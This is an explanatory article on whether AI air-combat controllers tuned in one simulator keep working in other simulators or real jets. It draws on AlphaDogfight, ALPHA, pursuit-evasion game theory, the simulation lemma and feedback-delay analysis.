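# Do AI air-combat controllers work outside the simulator they were tuned in?

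## How an air-combat controller comes to depend on a simulator

An air-combat controller is a program that turns information about a fight into commands for an aircraft, such as turn, climb, slow down or fire. Computer-flown dogfights go back at least to a NASA programme of the 1970s (Pierron and Lahire, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*), and since 2016 some controllers have beaten human pilots in simulators. Most of the work happens in simulation because learning takes a great deal of practice, and data from real aircraft are scarce, costly and often secret (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026, *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*).

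Suppose an AI controller has won every one of several thousand simulated fights, and engineers load it unchanged into a real jet. The jet rolls a little more slowly than the simulated one did. Its radar loses the opponent for two seconds in the middle of a turn. The human opponent tries something that no simulated opponent tried. The controller may keep winning, win less often or crash. Its simulated record doesn't show which will happen, because it won all those fights in one mathematical model of aircraft, sensors, weapons and opponents. Any regularities it exploits come from that model, and only some of them also hold in real flight.

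The kind of fight determines which parts of the simulator matter most. Within visual range (WVR), manoeuvre, guns and short-range missiles decide the outcome, so a dogfighting controller depends most on the simulated airframe. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) puts the limit of visual range at roughly 12 kilometres on a clear day, depending on the size of the target. Beyond visual range (BVR), radar, longer-range missiles and timing decide the outcome, and the controller must choose when to fire, how to break a radar lock and how to make an incoming missile run out of energy. It therefore depends on the simulated radar and missiles, and outsiders can do little to check the radar because armed forces usually classify its true performance.

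### What the simulator contains

A controller's training simulator is the one in which developers train or tune it. The simulator used in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between dogfighting programs that ended in 2020, is a convenient example because its rules are short and public. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built it, partly from open-source software, and the contestants supplied only their controllers (DeMay, 2022). Pope, Ide and colleagues entered one of those controllers and give the details in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021).

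Both sides flew an F-16. A flight dynamics model, a set of equations and data tables, computed how each aircraft responded to its controls. The simulation had no radar or bullets. Each controller received the positions, speeds and attitudes of both aircraft without noise and could act fifty times per simulated second. An aircraft took damage whenever it was between 500 and 3,000 feet from its opponent and inside a two-degree cone projecting from the opponent's nose. The damage rate was (3000 − d)/2500 per second, where d is the distance in feet, so it was half as high at 1,750 feet as at 500. An aircraft lost if it sank below 1,000 feet, and the fight was a draw after 300 seconds. Starting positions ranged from a clear advantage to a clear disadvantage.

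Flight dynamics models vary widely in detail. A point-mass model treats the vehicle as a dot with a speed and a direction but no orientation. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), an open simulator for BVR combat, uses one for missiles: mass times acceleration equals thrust minus drag along the flight path, plus two steering forces at right angles to it, plus weight. A six-degree-of-freedom model adds rotation about three axes. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) uses such a model of the F-16, with 13 equations: three each for forces, turning moments, orientation and position, and one for the engine's delay in delivering the commanded thrust. The difference matters for a gun because a point-mass model doesn't represent where the nose points. In a hard turn, a real fighter's nose points well inside its flight path, often by more than the width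 of that two-degree cone.

JSBSim is an open-source flight dynamics model in which a text file describes each aircraft type. Eight of the 22 studies that Pierron and Lahire tabulate use it. JSBSim's developers state that its models of named military aircraft are approximations from public information, for educational or entertainment use only. A controller trained on JSBSim's F-16 has therefore learned to fly an approximation of the real aircraft.

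AFSIM, a simulation framework that the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) manages, covers whole missions, including aircraft, sensors, communications and weapons. AFRL's *Advanced Framework for Simulation Integration & Modeling* (2022) lists component models ranging from detailed physics to simple effects. US agencies and eligible companies get the software free, may receive classified data sets with it and can write their own plug-ins, according to DSIAC (2023), a US defence information centre. Two controllers "trained in AFSIM" may therefore have been trained on quite different aircraft models.

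### How the model gets into the controller

Traditionally, developers write the rules by hand. They interview pilots, turn the answers into a conceptual model and code it as a decision tree or a similar script. The tactics come from people, but a rule about breaking away from a close pursuer still needs a number for "close". A developer who tries out values in a simulator will keep the one that lets the simulated aircraft survive, so the number depends on how tightly the simulated aircraft turns and how far the simulated gun reaches. Hand-written controllers are easier to inspect than learned ones, which helps an engineer find such numbers.

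Fuzzy rules make the thresholds gradual. "Close" has a value between 0 and 1 that rises as the distance shrinks, and AND returns the smaller of two values. If an opponent counts as "in pursuit" to degree 0.9 and as "close" to degree 0.4, the rule "if in pursuit and close, jink" has strength 0.4, and the aircraft jinks if that exceeds a chosen level. An evolutionary algorithm can tune these levels and the curves that convert measurements such as distance into degrees. It creates a population of controllers, gives each a fitness score from simulated fights, recombines and mutates the better ones, and repeats.

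Ernest and Cohen (2016), in *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*, present ALPHA, a BVR controller that a learning system tuned in a similar way. Each candidate fought in its own copy of AFSIM, first against an older Air Force controller and later against fixed versions of ALPHA. The score fell for as long as any of ALPHA's aircraft were in danger, so a narrow win scored worse than a safe one. In the mission they analyse, ALPHA had four aircraft with medium-range missiles against two with longer-range missiles and the support of a radar plane. Thresholds that work for that imbalance may not work for another. ALPHA could adjust somewhat during a fight. If opponents kept evading its shots, it changed the range at which it fired. Nicholas Ernest, its developer, still called it "just a very high-tech controller for a very specific problem" in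 WVXU's *UC grad beats Air Force simulated sparring match*.

Dynamic programming takes in the model most openly. It assigns every situation s a value V(s), the reward that the best play from there will earn, by solving

V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next situations s′. Here a is an action, R the immediate reward, γ a discount on later rewards, and T the probability that action a leads from s to s′. T is the simulator written out as a table, and in a duel it must include an assumption about the opponent's next move. The table soon grows too large to handle, so McGrew, How and colleagues (2010) approximated V from sampled trajectories. They also simplified the fight to level flight at fixed speed and gave the learning aircraft a slight performance advantage. An optimal answer to those equations is optimal for that fight, and the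 mathematics promises nothing about a fight with other values of T.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. It produces a policy, a learned function from observations to actions, usually a neural network. All of the learner's experience comes from the output of the simulator's equations of motion and the behaviour of the opponents the developers chose. Pope and colleagues used thirty opponents in addition to self-play, in which a policy trains against current or earlier copies of itself. Researchers call most of these methods "model-free", which can mislead, since the term means only that the learner never receives the equations themselves.

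The policy also learns the simulator's rules through its reward. Damage was too rare to learn from, so Pope and colleagues added rewards for intermediate steps. The reward for lining up a shot was high when the target was between about 1,000 and 2,900 feet away, which matches the simulated gun's range. A penalty for flying low began at around 1,300 feet, just above the altitude at which an aircraft lost the fight. If the gun changes or the minimum altitude is raised later, the policy will still fly by the old distances.

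### Tactical commands and the inner loop

How much a policy learns about a particular aircraft depends on the level at which it gives commands. A high-level policy gives tactical commands, such as a heading, an altitude, a speed or a shot. An aircraft-specific controller, called the inner loop, turns those commands into movements of the control surfaces and throttle. In BVR Sim, the policy decides every 0.4 seconds whether to fire and how much to change heading (by up to 45 degrees), altitude (by up to 80 metres) and speed (by up to 80 metres per second). The inner loop has separate settings for each family of fighter. In the faster of the simulator's two versions, JSBSim advances the aircraft in steps of at most 0.02 seconds, so there are at least twenty physics steps between decisions.

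Dantas and colleagues limit the learned part further. Their policy replaces a single node in a hand-written behaviour tree, a branching script whose other parts handle collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base. The policy picks a heading and an airspeed and holds them for about five seconds. Altitude stays constant during the fight.

The AlphaDogfight controllers worked at the lower level, with aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle inputs. Even these inputs control the aircraft less directly than their names suggest. Designers gave the F-16 relaxed stability to make it more agile, so it needs its flight-control computer to return to steady flight after a disturbance. Search calls the pilot's stick movement a "request" to that computer.

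A policy that issues tactical commands does not need to learn how a particular aircraft type responds to its ailerons. For a new aircraft, engineers can fit a new inner loop and, in principle, leave the policy unchanged. But a policy trained on a single type still depends on that type somewhat, because it learned its timing there, and a 45-degree turn takes longer and loses more speed in some aircraft than in others.

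### Four things that can change

Aircraft differ in lift, drag, mass, thrust and response to the stick, but Pierron and Lahire found that published experiments often pit identical airframes against each other in symmetrical fights, so the controller encounters only one set of flight dynamics.

Different sensors give a controller different information about the same fight. A controller trained on perfect state information has had no practice with a missing or false position for the opponent. Real flight does not necessarily test this. According to Search, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI programs have flown, gave those programs the opponent's own data instead of sensor readings.

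A controller can fail when the opponent or scenario changes, even if the physics stays the same. Scenario changes include different starting positions, numbers of aircraft and scoring rules. Dantas and colleagues warn that their policy may have overfitted, or adjusted too closely to predictable opponents, because those opponents do not adapt. Ernest and Cohen raised the same worry about human opponents, who might fly inefficient or even suicidal manoeuvres just to confuse the program.

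The last change is a move to another simulator's code, which can matter even when the simulated aircraft is nominally the same. Programs differ in their time steps, rounding and order of calculations. BVR Sim has Python and C++ versions of the same task, and Sun and Tan caution that the two do not produce identical numbers. When Pope and colleagues moved their networks to a different type of graphics processor, without changing the simulator, identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million. The error compounded over fifty decisions a second, and some wins became losses. The team suspected rounding in the hardware but did not establish the cause. To address the problem, they trained with observations cut to six decimal places and actions cut to two. Rewriting a simulator would probably change the numbers more than switching processors did.

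The real jet in the opening example changes everything at once, because real physics replaces the simulator's code. Engineers call the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and in real flight the sim-to-real gap, and they try to reduce it in two ways. System identification estimates the simulator's parameters from measurements of the real aircraft. Domain randomisation varies those parameters during training, so the policy has to handle a range of aircraft that, with luck, includes the real one.

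Researchers disagree about whether accuracy or robustness matters more. Dantas and colleagues hold that simulation is usable only if it is faithful, since more of the learning survives when the model is closer to reality. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) favours robustness over accuracy. That project fitted its aircraft model to data from three flights, got a mediocre fit with no correlation above 0.8, and relied on domain randomisation and other techniques to compensate. It includes real flights, on a small aircraft, while Dantas and colleagues have so far worked only in simulation. The two positions are partly compatible, because randomisation needs a range of values with a sensible centre and width, and measurements supply both.

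### Three meanings of transfer

A report that a controller "transferred" may mean any of three things. The most demanding is that the controller worked in a new setting while frozen, meaning developers did not retrain or retune it. Only this kind of transfer shows what the existing controller can do outside its training simulator.

Transfer after retuning allows further training, or new thresholds, in the new setting. It shows how much of a head start the old controller gives, which can be valuable where practice is expensive. Gorton and colleagues list the usual measures. "Jumpstart" is initial performance on the new task, "time to threshold" is the training saved in reaching a given standard, and "asymptotic performance" is the improvement in the final level. A jumpstart score taken before any new learning in effect tests the frozen controller, while the other two measures also reflect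 the retraining.

Developers may also carry over only the training method, using the same algorithm, network design and style of reward to train a new controller in a new simulator. The new controller then depends on that simulator's model. Its success is evidence about the engineers and their tools, but doesn't show whether the old controller would have worked in the new simulator.

Having two layers of control makes it harder to tell whether a controller was frozen. Sun and Tan tested a frozen policy on aircraft it had never flown, but in the main condition they gave each aircraft its own inner-loop settings, so the system as a whole was not frozen. Flight tests raise a similar difficulty because engineers may adjust the software between test points, which are planned manoeuvres or engagements with set starting conditions. If they do, no single frozen controller has flown the whole series.

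## What theory says about errors in the model

An error of a few per cent in a simulated aircraft may cost a controller almost nothing, or it may cost it the fight. A level turn shows how both can happen. In such a turn the wings have to hold the aircraft up and also pull it round a circle. The load factor n is the lift divided by the weight, and pilots call a turn with n = 7 a 7 g turn. The upward part of the lift must equal the weight, so by Pythagoras's theorem the sideways part is √(n² − 1) times the weight. This gives a turn rate, in radians per second, of

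ω = g√(n² − 1) / V

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and V is the speed.

At 200 metres per second, an aircraft with a load factor of n = 7 turns at about 19.5 degrees a second with a radius of 589 metres. At n = 6.5 it turns at about 18.0 degrees a second with a radius of 635 metres. Where lift sets the limit, an aircraft 8 per cent heavier than its model would lose that half g. A controller that repeated the commands that worked in the simulator, without correcting for the difference, would be about 28 degrees short of its intended heading after 20 seconds. The nose would be off by two degrees, the width of the AlphaDogfight gun's cone, within a second and a half.

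Practical controllers use feedback. One that measures its heading will keep turning until it points the right way, but a half circle will take about three-quarters of a second longer than it did in the simulator. This delay hardly matters against a target that flies straight, but the aircraft may never make it up against an opponent who is also turning, because steering can't raise the airframe's maximum turn rate.

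### Thresholds in pursuit games

The mathematician Rufus Isaacs worked out when such a shortfall decides a chase. He wrote *Games of Pursuit* in 1951 for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, according to the *Brief Biography* by INFORMS, a society for operations research. He set out the full theory in his 1965 book *Differential Games*. A differential game is a contest in which both players steer continuously and equations of motion determine where they go. Pierron and Lahire credit Isaacs's work with inspiring decades of air-combat research.

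His best-known example is the homicidal chauffeur game. A driver tries to run over a pedestrian in an endless, empty car park. The car is faster than the pedestrian but has a minimum turning radius R, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly. The driver wins if the distance between them falls to the capture radius c. Each player knows the other's position and abilities.

*The Homicidal Chauffeur and Other Games* gives an elementary solution that plots the pedestrian's position as the driver sees it, with the car fixed at the centre and pointing up the page. When the car turns right, the pedestrian's dot swings left around the centre of the car's turning circle. The pedestrian is in danger just ahead of the car but safe around the centres of its two tightest turning circles, one on each side, because the car can't turn sharply enough to reach those areas. The driver steers to swing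 the dot towards the front of the car, while the pedestrian runs to bring it towards a safe area.

With best play by both, there is a path on each side of the car along which the dot just grazes the capture circle. These two curves form what Isaacs called the barrier. If they meet ahead of the car, they enclose a patch of ground, and the driver can catch only a pedestrian who starts inside it. If they don't meet, the driver can catch anyone, if necessary by driving off to a distance and coming back. The driver has this guarantee when

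c/R > √(1 − μ²) + μ arcsin μ − 1

where μ is the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's. Bopardikar, Bullo and Hespanha, in *A cooperative Homicidal Chauffeur game*, take an equivalent condition from Isaacs.

For a pedestrian at half the car's speed, the right-hand side is 0.128, so the driver is sure to win if the car's turning radius is less than 7.8 times the capture radius. If the capture radius is one metre, a car with a turning radius of 7.5 metres always wins. With a turning radius of 8 metres, the pedestrian can dodge the car forever unless he starts too close in front of it. The two turning radii differ by 7 per cent, slightly less than the difference between those of the 7 g and 6.5 g turns.

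An error in the model can also reverse the best manoeuvre. When the pedestrian is close beside the car, the driver can't reach him by turning towards him and should first turn away to gain room. In the version of the game where capture is certain, the barrier separates positions that call for a hard turn towards the pedestrian from those that call for a hard turn away. Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues (2025) prove in *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* that the barriers for two different pedestrian speeds never cross. If the pedestrian is between the two barriers, one speed therefore calls for a hard turn towards him and the other for a hard turn away. When the driver's estimate of the speed is only slightly wrong, few positions lie between the barriers, but in those positions the driver turns hard in the wrong direction.

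A fighter is more like the car than the pedestrian because it has a minimum turning radius, as both players do in Isaacs's game of Two Cars. *Interception in differential pursuit/evasion games* (Morgan, 2011) rederives two conditions, due to Cockayne, under which the pursuer can catch the target from any starting position. The pursuer must be faster, and its maximum sideways acceleration, v²/R, must be at least as large as the target's, where v is speed and R is minimum turning radius. In a level turn, this acceleration equals g√(n² − 1), where n is the maximum load factor. A slightly faster pursuer that can pull 7 g is therefore certain to catch a target that can also pull 7 g. If the pursuer's real limit is 6.5 g, it loses this guarantee however fast it flies, because the target can reach some points at times when the pursuer can't, though the pursuer may still win from many starting positions.

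Fights between identical aircraft lie exactly on this boundary. Neither side can force a capture from every starting position, but the slightest speed advantage would let one side do so, given enough time. Under a time limit, a small advantage may not be enough. At 200 metres per second, a 1 per cent advantage closes the distance by 2 metres every second, so making up a kilometre takes more than eight minutes, longer than the five-minute maximum for an AlphaDogfight match.

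These games assume a flat plane, constant speeds, fixed roles and perfect information. Real fighters trade height for speed and can swap roles within seconds, so we shouldn't expect the exact formulas to predict a dogfight. But they do explain why the comparison between two aircraft can matter more than the accuracy of either model. Some simulators can't represent that comparison at all. According to *Minimum Paths to Interception of a Moving Target*, a report from Australia's defence research organisation, entities in some military simulations move from point to point with no limit on how tightly they turn. A controller tuned in one of these simulations could learn pursuits that no aircraft can fly.

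### The simulation lemma

Pursuit games concern particular vehicles. The simulation lemma of reinforcement learning applies to any model at all, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002. Take one fixed policy π and run it in two models, M and M̂, that have the same situations and actions. Let V(s) be the total discounted reward that the policy can expect in M from situation s, and V̂(s) the same total in M̂. Then, for every s,

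|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ ε_P R_max / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here ε_R is the largest difference between the two models' immediate rewards for any situation and action. ε_P is the largest sum, for any situation and action, of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two models assign to each possible next situation, and it can't exceed 2. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and γ is again the discount on later rewards. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the lemma in this form, with V_max standing for R_max/(1 − γ), the most any policy could earn.

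The first term is the reward error added up over an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The second term contains the square of that horizon because the models can differ at each step in where they place a share ε_P/2 of the probability. Each such difference can remove all the reward from the rest of the horizon, and this can happen on about 1/(1 − γ) steps.

With γ = 0.999, the horizon is about 1,000 decisions, or 20 seconds at the AlphaDogfight rate of fifty a second, and the maximum value is 1,000 R_max. If the rewards agree exactly and ε_P is 0.001, the models disagree about only one two-thousandth of the probability at each step, but the lemma still allows a policy's value to differ between them by 499.5 R_max, about half the maximum. Lobel and Parr point out that the bound doubles when a developer trains the best policy for M̂ and then uses it in M, because the error can raise the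 chosen policy's score and also lower the score of the policy that would have been better. In this example, the doubled bound is about equal to the maximum value.

### Why the worst case is loose

Part of the looseness is double counting. The usual proof charges for a fresh amount of misplaced probability at every step, even after the charges add up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead follow the overlap between the two models' predictions, which keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε_P/2 of its size at each step. For rewards between 0 and 1 their bound is

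1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_P/2))

and the permitted loss in the example falls from a half of the maximum to a third.

No general bound can be lower than this one, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of models that reaches it. One model stays forever in a situation that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the other, each step has a probability of ε_P/2 of moving to a situation that gives no reward and has no way out. Air combat has situations with no way out, such as hitting the ground or being hit by a missile, and an error that makes either slightly more likely at every step comes close to the worst case. Most flying errors are milder, because an aircraft that drifts off course can come back.

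The lemma also uses the largest error across all situations, including those the policy never reaches. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that uses the average error over the situations the policy visits in the approximate model. In that version, a bad model of how an F-16 spins does not affect the bound if the policy never spins the aircraft.

The way the lemma measures error is a bigger problem for flight simulators. If a simulator predicts one exact next position and the real aircraft arrives a millimetre away, the two positions don't coincide, so ε_P takes its maximum value of 2, as it would for an error of a kilometre. Most flight dynamics models predict exact positions, so for them the lemma permits almost any loss. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) recommends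 measures such as the Wasserstein distance for continuous problems. This distance depends on how far probability has to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one, so a millimetre counts for less than a kilometre.

Dann and colleagues argue that a simulator with a small average error can still be inadequate, because training tends to find the errors that make reward too easy to earn. A model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that the policy learns to visit repeatedly. For example, if a simulated jet loses slightly too little speed in one kind of climbing turn, a policy could learn to favour that turn in combat.

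Their remedy is to fit the simulator through a contest in which one player looks for the policy whose value differs most between the simulator and reality, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that difference. In their experiments on control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The approach needs new measurements from the real system wherever the search finds a weakness, and in air combat those would have to come from flight tests. It also allows the simulator to leave out details that don't affect the task. For example, if a television in the background shows static, a model without the static is a perfect simulator for the task, even though it predicts the scene badly.

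Dann and colleagues also warn that two models can agree on the highest score any policy could reach and still have completely different best policies. So if the best controller in one simulator wins as often as the best controller in another, an engineer learns very little about whether either would work in the other simulator.

In a duel, the model includes the opponent, which makes the worst case harder to dismiss as unrealistic. Unlike air density, an opponent can deliberately exploit a controller's weaknesses. A human pilot who notices that the controller always breaks left will try to create a situation where breaking left is fatal.

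### What feedback corrects

A controller with feedback measures the result of its commands and adjusts them. Patra, Jha and Hota (2026), in *Finite-Time Capture by a Dubins Pursuer Against Unknown Evader Strategies*, give an example simple enough to follow on paper. Their pursuer has constant speed and a limited turn rate, and it chases a slower evader that can change direction instantly. Let α be the angle between the pursuer's heading and the line to the evader. The pursuer turns at a rate with two parts. One cancels the effect of its own motion on α, and the other is kα, where the gain k sets how strongly it reacts. The angle then obeys

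dα/dt = −kα + d

where d is the evader's sideways speed divided by its distance. The pursuer knows neither the evader's heading nor its current speed, so it can't calculate d. It doesn't need to. Whatever the evader does, α shrinks until it is no larger than the greatest possible d divided by k.

Many errors in an aircraft model would be just as harmless in this equation. If the real aircraft delivered only 93 per cent of the commanded turn rate, the effective gain would drop by 7 per cent and d would gain a small extra term. The pursuer would settle a little further off the line but still close in. The simulation lemma allows for each small error to wipe out all future reward, and does not account for a good feedback loop removing most of an error before the next one arrives.

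The correction works only while the aircraft can still turn more tightly. Once the controller commands the tightest possible turn, a larger error can't produce a larger response. Isaacs's optimal driver spends the whole turn at this limit and then switches abruptly to driving straight. Patra and colleagues note that noisy measurements can make such a command flip back and forth at the switch. A policy trained to get the most performance from a simulated airframe is also likely to spend much of a fight near the airframe's limits, where feedback helps least.

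### Delay

Feedback can also make things worse if it arrives late. Suppose that the controller reacts to the angle as it was τ seconds ago:

dα/dt = −k α(t − τ)

The product kτ determines whether the aircraft settles. Below 1/e (about 0.37), the angle shrinks smoothly to zero. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the aircraft overshoots and swings back but eventually settles. Above π/2, each swing is larger than the one before, because by the time a correction takes effect, the error has changed sign and the correction adds to it. In a real aircraft, the swings would grow until the controls reached their limits.

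With a gain k of 5 per second and a delay τ of 0.2 seconds, kτ is 1 and the controller settles. If the real delay is 0.4 seconds, kτ is 2 and the controller never settles, even though the airframe's lift and drag are unchanged. Sensors, data links, computers, control surfaces and engines all add delay. A simulator that supplies fresh, perfect positions at every step omits much of this delay, so training in it does not discourage a high gain.

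An engineer can lower the gain k to keep the loop stable despite a delay τ, but this weakens the correction of all other errors. A steady disturbance d leaves an error of d/k, and stability requires k to be less than π/(2τ), so the remaining error must be greater than 2dτ/π. Doubling the delay doubles this limit. Delay is itself a model error, and it also limits how well feedback can correct the others.

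Late information about the opponent causes a different problem. Isaacs (1955), in *The problem of aiming and evasion*, studied a marksman who learns a moving target's position only after a time lag, while the target manoeuvres to spoil his prediction. Even the simplest nontrivial version proved difficult. In the RAND text of the paper, Isaacs reports that the marksman has no optimal strategy, only an ideal one that every nearly optimal strategy resembles. A fighter in a 7 g turn accelerates sideways at about 68 metres per second squared, so if it was flying straight, it can be 8.5 metres from its predicted position after half a second and 34 metres after one second. A better flight dynamics model won't remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the other pilot's choice.

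### Planning for the worst, and the price

If engineers can't make the model exact, they can list the models that might be true and design for all of them. Robust optimisation chooses the policy π that maximises

min over M in U of V_M(π)

where U, the uncertainty set, contains every model considered possible and V_M(π) is the policy's value in model M. The policy's score is its score in the least favourable model.

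In an invented example, an aggressive attack wins 90 per cent of fights if the aircraft turns at 19.5 degrees a second, as the simulator assumes, but only 30 per cent if it turns at 18.0. A cautious attack wins 70 per cent either way. Robust optimisation picks the cautious attack, which gives up 20 percentage points if the simulator is right and gains 40 if it is wrong. Domain randomisation usually maximises the average over the range instead, so it gives up less when the simulator is accurate but protects less when it isn't. Here it would pick the aggressive attack as long as the chance of the slower turn was below one in three.

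For an evader at half the pursuer's speed, the guarantee for Patra and colleagues' pursuit law requires a turning radius below 0.39 times the capture radius. Isaacs's optimal driver, who knows the evader's speed exactly, is sure to win with a turning radius up to 7.8 times the capture radius, twenty times as large. Some of that gap comes from cautious steps in the proof and from requiring a smooth command, so the effect of not knowing the evader's speed is probably smaller. The gap still suggests that a guarantee covering every possibility can require an aircraft far more agile than the task does.

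The uncertainty set is the weak point of the method. Dann and colleagues observe that robust control often requires this set to be known in advance. If the real aircraft lies outside it, the guarantee doesn't apply, and if the set is too wide, the policy becomes overly cautious. The problem is worse when the uncertainty is about an opponent. Exarchos and Tsiotras, in *An Asymmetric Version of the Two Car Pursuit-Evasion Game*, note that formulas for the barrier are often impractical because they assume that each player knows the other's exact manoeuvring ability. They instead assume that the pursuer can turn instantly, which is the worst case for the evader. An evader at least as fast as this pursuer escapes whenever its velocity has no component towards the pursuer, and it can apply this rule without knowing the pursuer's turning circle. But assuming instant turns also makes the evader treat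 some harmless positions as dangerous.

A pessimistic guess does not always help either. Patra and colleagues cite a result that a driver gains nothing by assuming that the evader is almost as fast as the car. A pursuer can instead estimate the opponent's ability during the fight, but the evader may be able to exploit this. Mahapatra and colleagues calculate that an evader can postpone capture from some starting positions by moving slowly at first and revealing its full speed later. They prove that this trick gives no advantage from others. Estimating the characteristics of one's own aircraft in flight is safer in this respect, because the opponent does not control the aircraft being measured.

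### Which errors should matter most

On this theory, the size of an error in the flight dynamics model is a poor predictor of how much it will hurt the controller's performance. The most damaging errors should be those that make the controller's aircraft look better than its opponent at the limits of turning, acceleration or weapon range, because even a small one can change who wins, and feedback can't supply the missing performance. Understating a delay should be about as damaging, at least for a high-gain controller. So should errors about what ends a fight, such as a missile's true range or the height lost in a dive, because the controller has no chance to correct them afterwards. An unfamiliar opponent may be worse than any of these errors, because he can look for the controller's weak points.

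A steady error that the controller can measure, such as a slightly wrong drag figure in gentle flight, should matter much less, provided the aircraft has enough control authority left to correct for it. An error that affects both aircraft equally should also have little effect on the contest between them, although it can still change the ratio of turning radius to gun range. Errors in parts of the flight envelope that neither aircraft enters should have no effect.

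The effect of tiny numerical differences is harder to explain. A stable feedback loop should damp them, yet changing the processor altered some of Pope and colleagues' results. Those fights were between identical aircraft, where the theory puts the threshold, so a tiny difference may have been enough to decide a close fight. If so, rounding errors should change individual results in even fights but not in lopsided ones.

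Which model errors matter most should depend on the level at which a policy gives commands. Errors in control response and delay should hurt a policy that works the stick and throttle itself, while wrong missile ranges and turning times should matter more to one that gives tactical commands. Putting a frozen policy into an unfamiliar aircraft, with and without a new inner loop, can test this prediction directly.

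## Matches against human pilots inside the training simulator

By the end of 1973, NASA had a program that won most of its simulated dogfights against experienced fighter pilots. Its Langley Research Center had built a simulator with two cockpits, each inside a 40-foot projection sphere, so that two pilots could fight each other. Because differences between pilots make it hard to tell whether one aircraft design is better than another, NASA hired Decision Science, a San Diego company, to write a computer opponent whose tactics would stay the same. *An Adaptive Maneuvering Logic Computer Program* (Burgin, Fogel and Phelps, 1975) describes the program.

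They first considered a library of textbook manoeuvres, with a decision tree for choosing among them. They dropped the idea partly because such a tree would have depended strongly on the aircraft's performance, so every new aircraft or opponent would have needed a new version of the program. Their alternative, the Adaptive Maneuvering Logic, works out its next move afresh at short intervals:

1. It fits a curve through the opponent's recent positions and extends the curve into the near future.
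2. It takes several trial manoeuvres, each a combination of bank angle, load factor and thrust, and predicts where each would put its own aircraft. The prediction uses a model of that aircraft, with data such as weight, wing area, thrust and drag.
3. It checks each predicted outcome against 15 conditions, such as whether the opponent would be in front and whether he could see the program's aircraft.
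4. It adds up the weights of the conditions that the outcome meets, and flies the manoeuvre with the highest total.

The developers usually set every weight to one, so a manoeuvre that met eleven conditions beat one that met nine.

This design keeps most of the aircraft model in data that a user can replace, but some numbers remain in the conditions. One condition requires the target to be within a set angle of the nose, such as 60 degrees. Another applies to a target directly off the wing and favours outcomes in which that angle is shrinking by 10 to 30 degrees a second. Other values might work better for a more agile aircraft.

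NASA later ran the same decision logic with two aerodynamic models, one very complete and the other representing mainly lift, drag and thrust. Both versions did extremely well against highly trained US fighter pilots, according to *Computer-automated opponent for manned air-to-air combat simulations* (Hankins, 1979). This is modest evidence that the tactics didn't depend on the fine detail of one model. But both versions flew in the same simulator, where the program's data described its aircraft correctly. In a real aircraft, any errors in those data would have made the program's predictions less accurate.

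### ALPHA and its fuzzy tree

ALPHA, the BVR controller from 2016, is harder to separate from its simulator because its tuned fuzzy rules contain much of its information about aircraft and missiles. An ordinary fuzzy system needs a rule for every combination of input labels. ALPHA takes in more than 150 inputs, so with three labels for each, a single system would need more than 10⁷¹ rules. Ernest and Cohen avoid this with a genetic fuzzy tree, a network of small fuzzy systems that pass results to one another. The tree has branches for high-level tactics, firing, evasion, situational awareness and "defensiveness", and a learning system tunes them all together. Because the decision is split up, the controller can miss an interaction between inputs that go to different parts of the tree.

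The defensiveness branch rates the danger that each threat poses to each of ALPHA's aircraft, from 0 to 100 per cent. It does this in two stages. The first combines the horizontal distance between the two aircraft with their altitudes to give an "effective range". Altitude matters because a missile launched from higher up flies further. The second combines the effective range with the threat's bearing and rate of turn to give the danger rating. With three labels per input, each stage needs 27 rules, or 54 in total, while a single system with all five original inputs would need 243.

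Ernest and Cohen don't publish the curves or rules, so the numbers in the following case are invented. A hostile aircraft is 30 nautical miles away and 15,000 feet higher. The first stage treats it as equivalent to a threat 24 miles away at the same height. The second stage counts 24 miles as "close" to degree 0.6 and "far" to degree 0.4, and the threat's bearing and turn both count fully as dangerous. Two rules then apply. One sets the danger at 90 per cent for a close threat, the other at 40 per cent for a far one. Weighting each by its strength gives

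0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70 per cent.

If ALPHA fires defensively only above 75 per cent, it holds its fire.

If the enemy's missile flew further than the simulated one, so that the right effective range was 18 miles, that range would count as "close" to degree 0.9. The danger rating should then have been 85 per cent, and the aircraft should have fired. The rules would still be sensible, but their numbers would be set for the simulated missile. The error would matter because this rating alone triggers ALPHA's defensive shots. The rating also decides which aircraft evade when ALPHA can't tell where an incoming missile is heading.

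### How EVE tuned it

The learning system, EVE, is a genetic fuzzy tree that Ernest's company, Psibernetix, designed to build other such trees. It adjusted ALPHA's fuzzy systems, thresholds and formations, and could run on a budget desktop computer. ALPHA's fitness score penalised danger, which depended on the reach of the simulated missiles, so the simulator influenced both the fights used to tune ALPHA and how those fights were scored.

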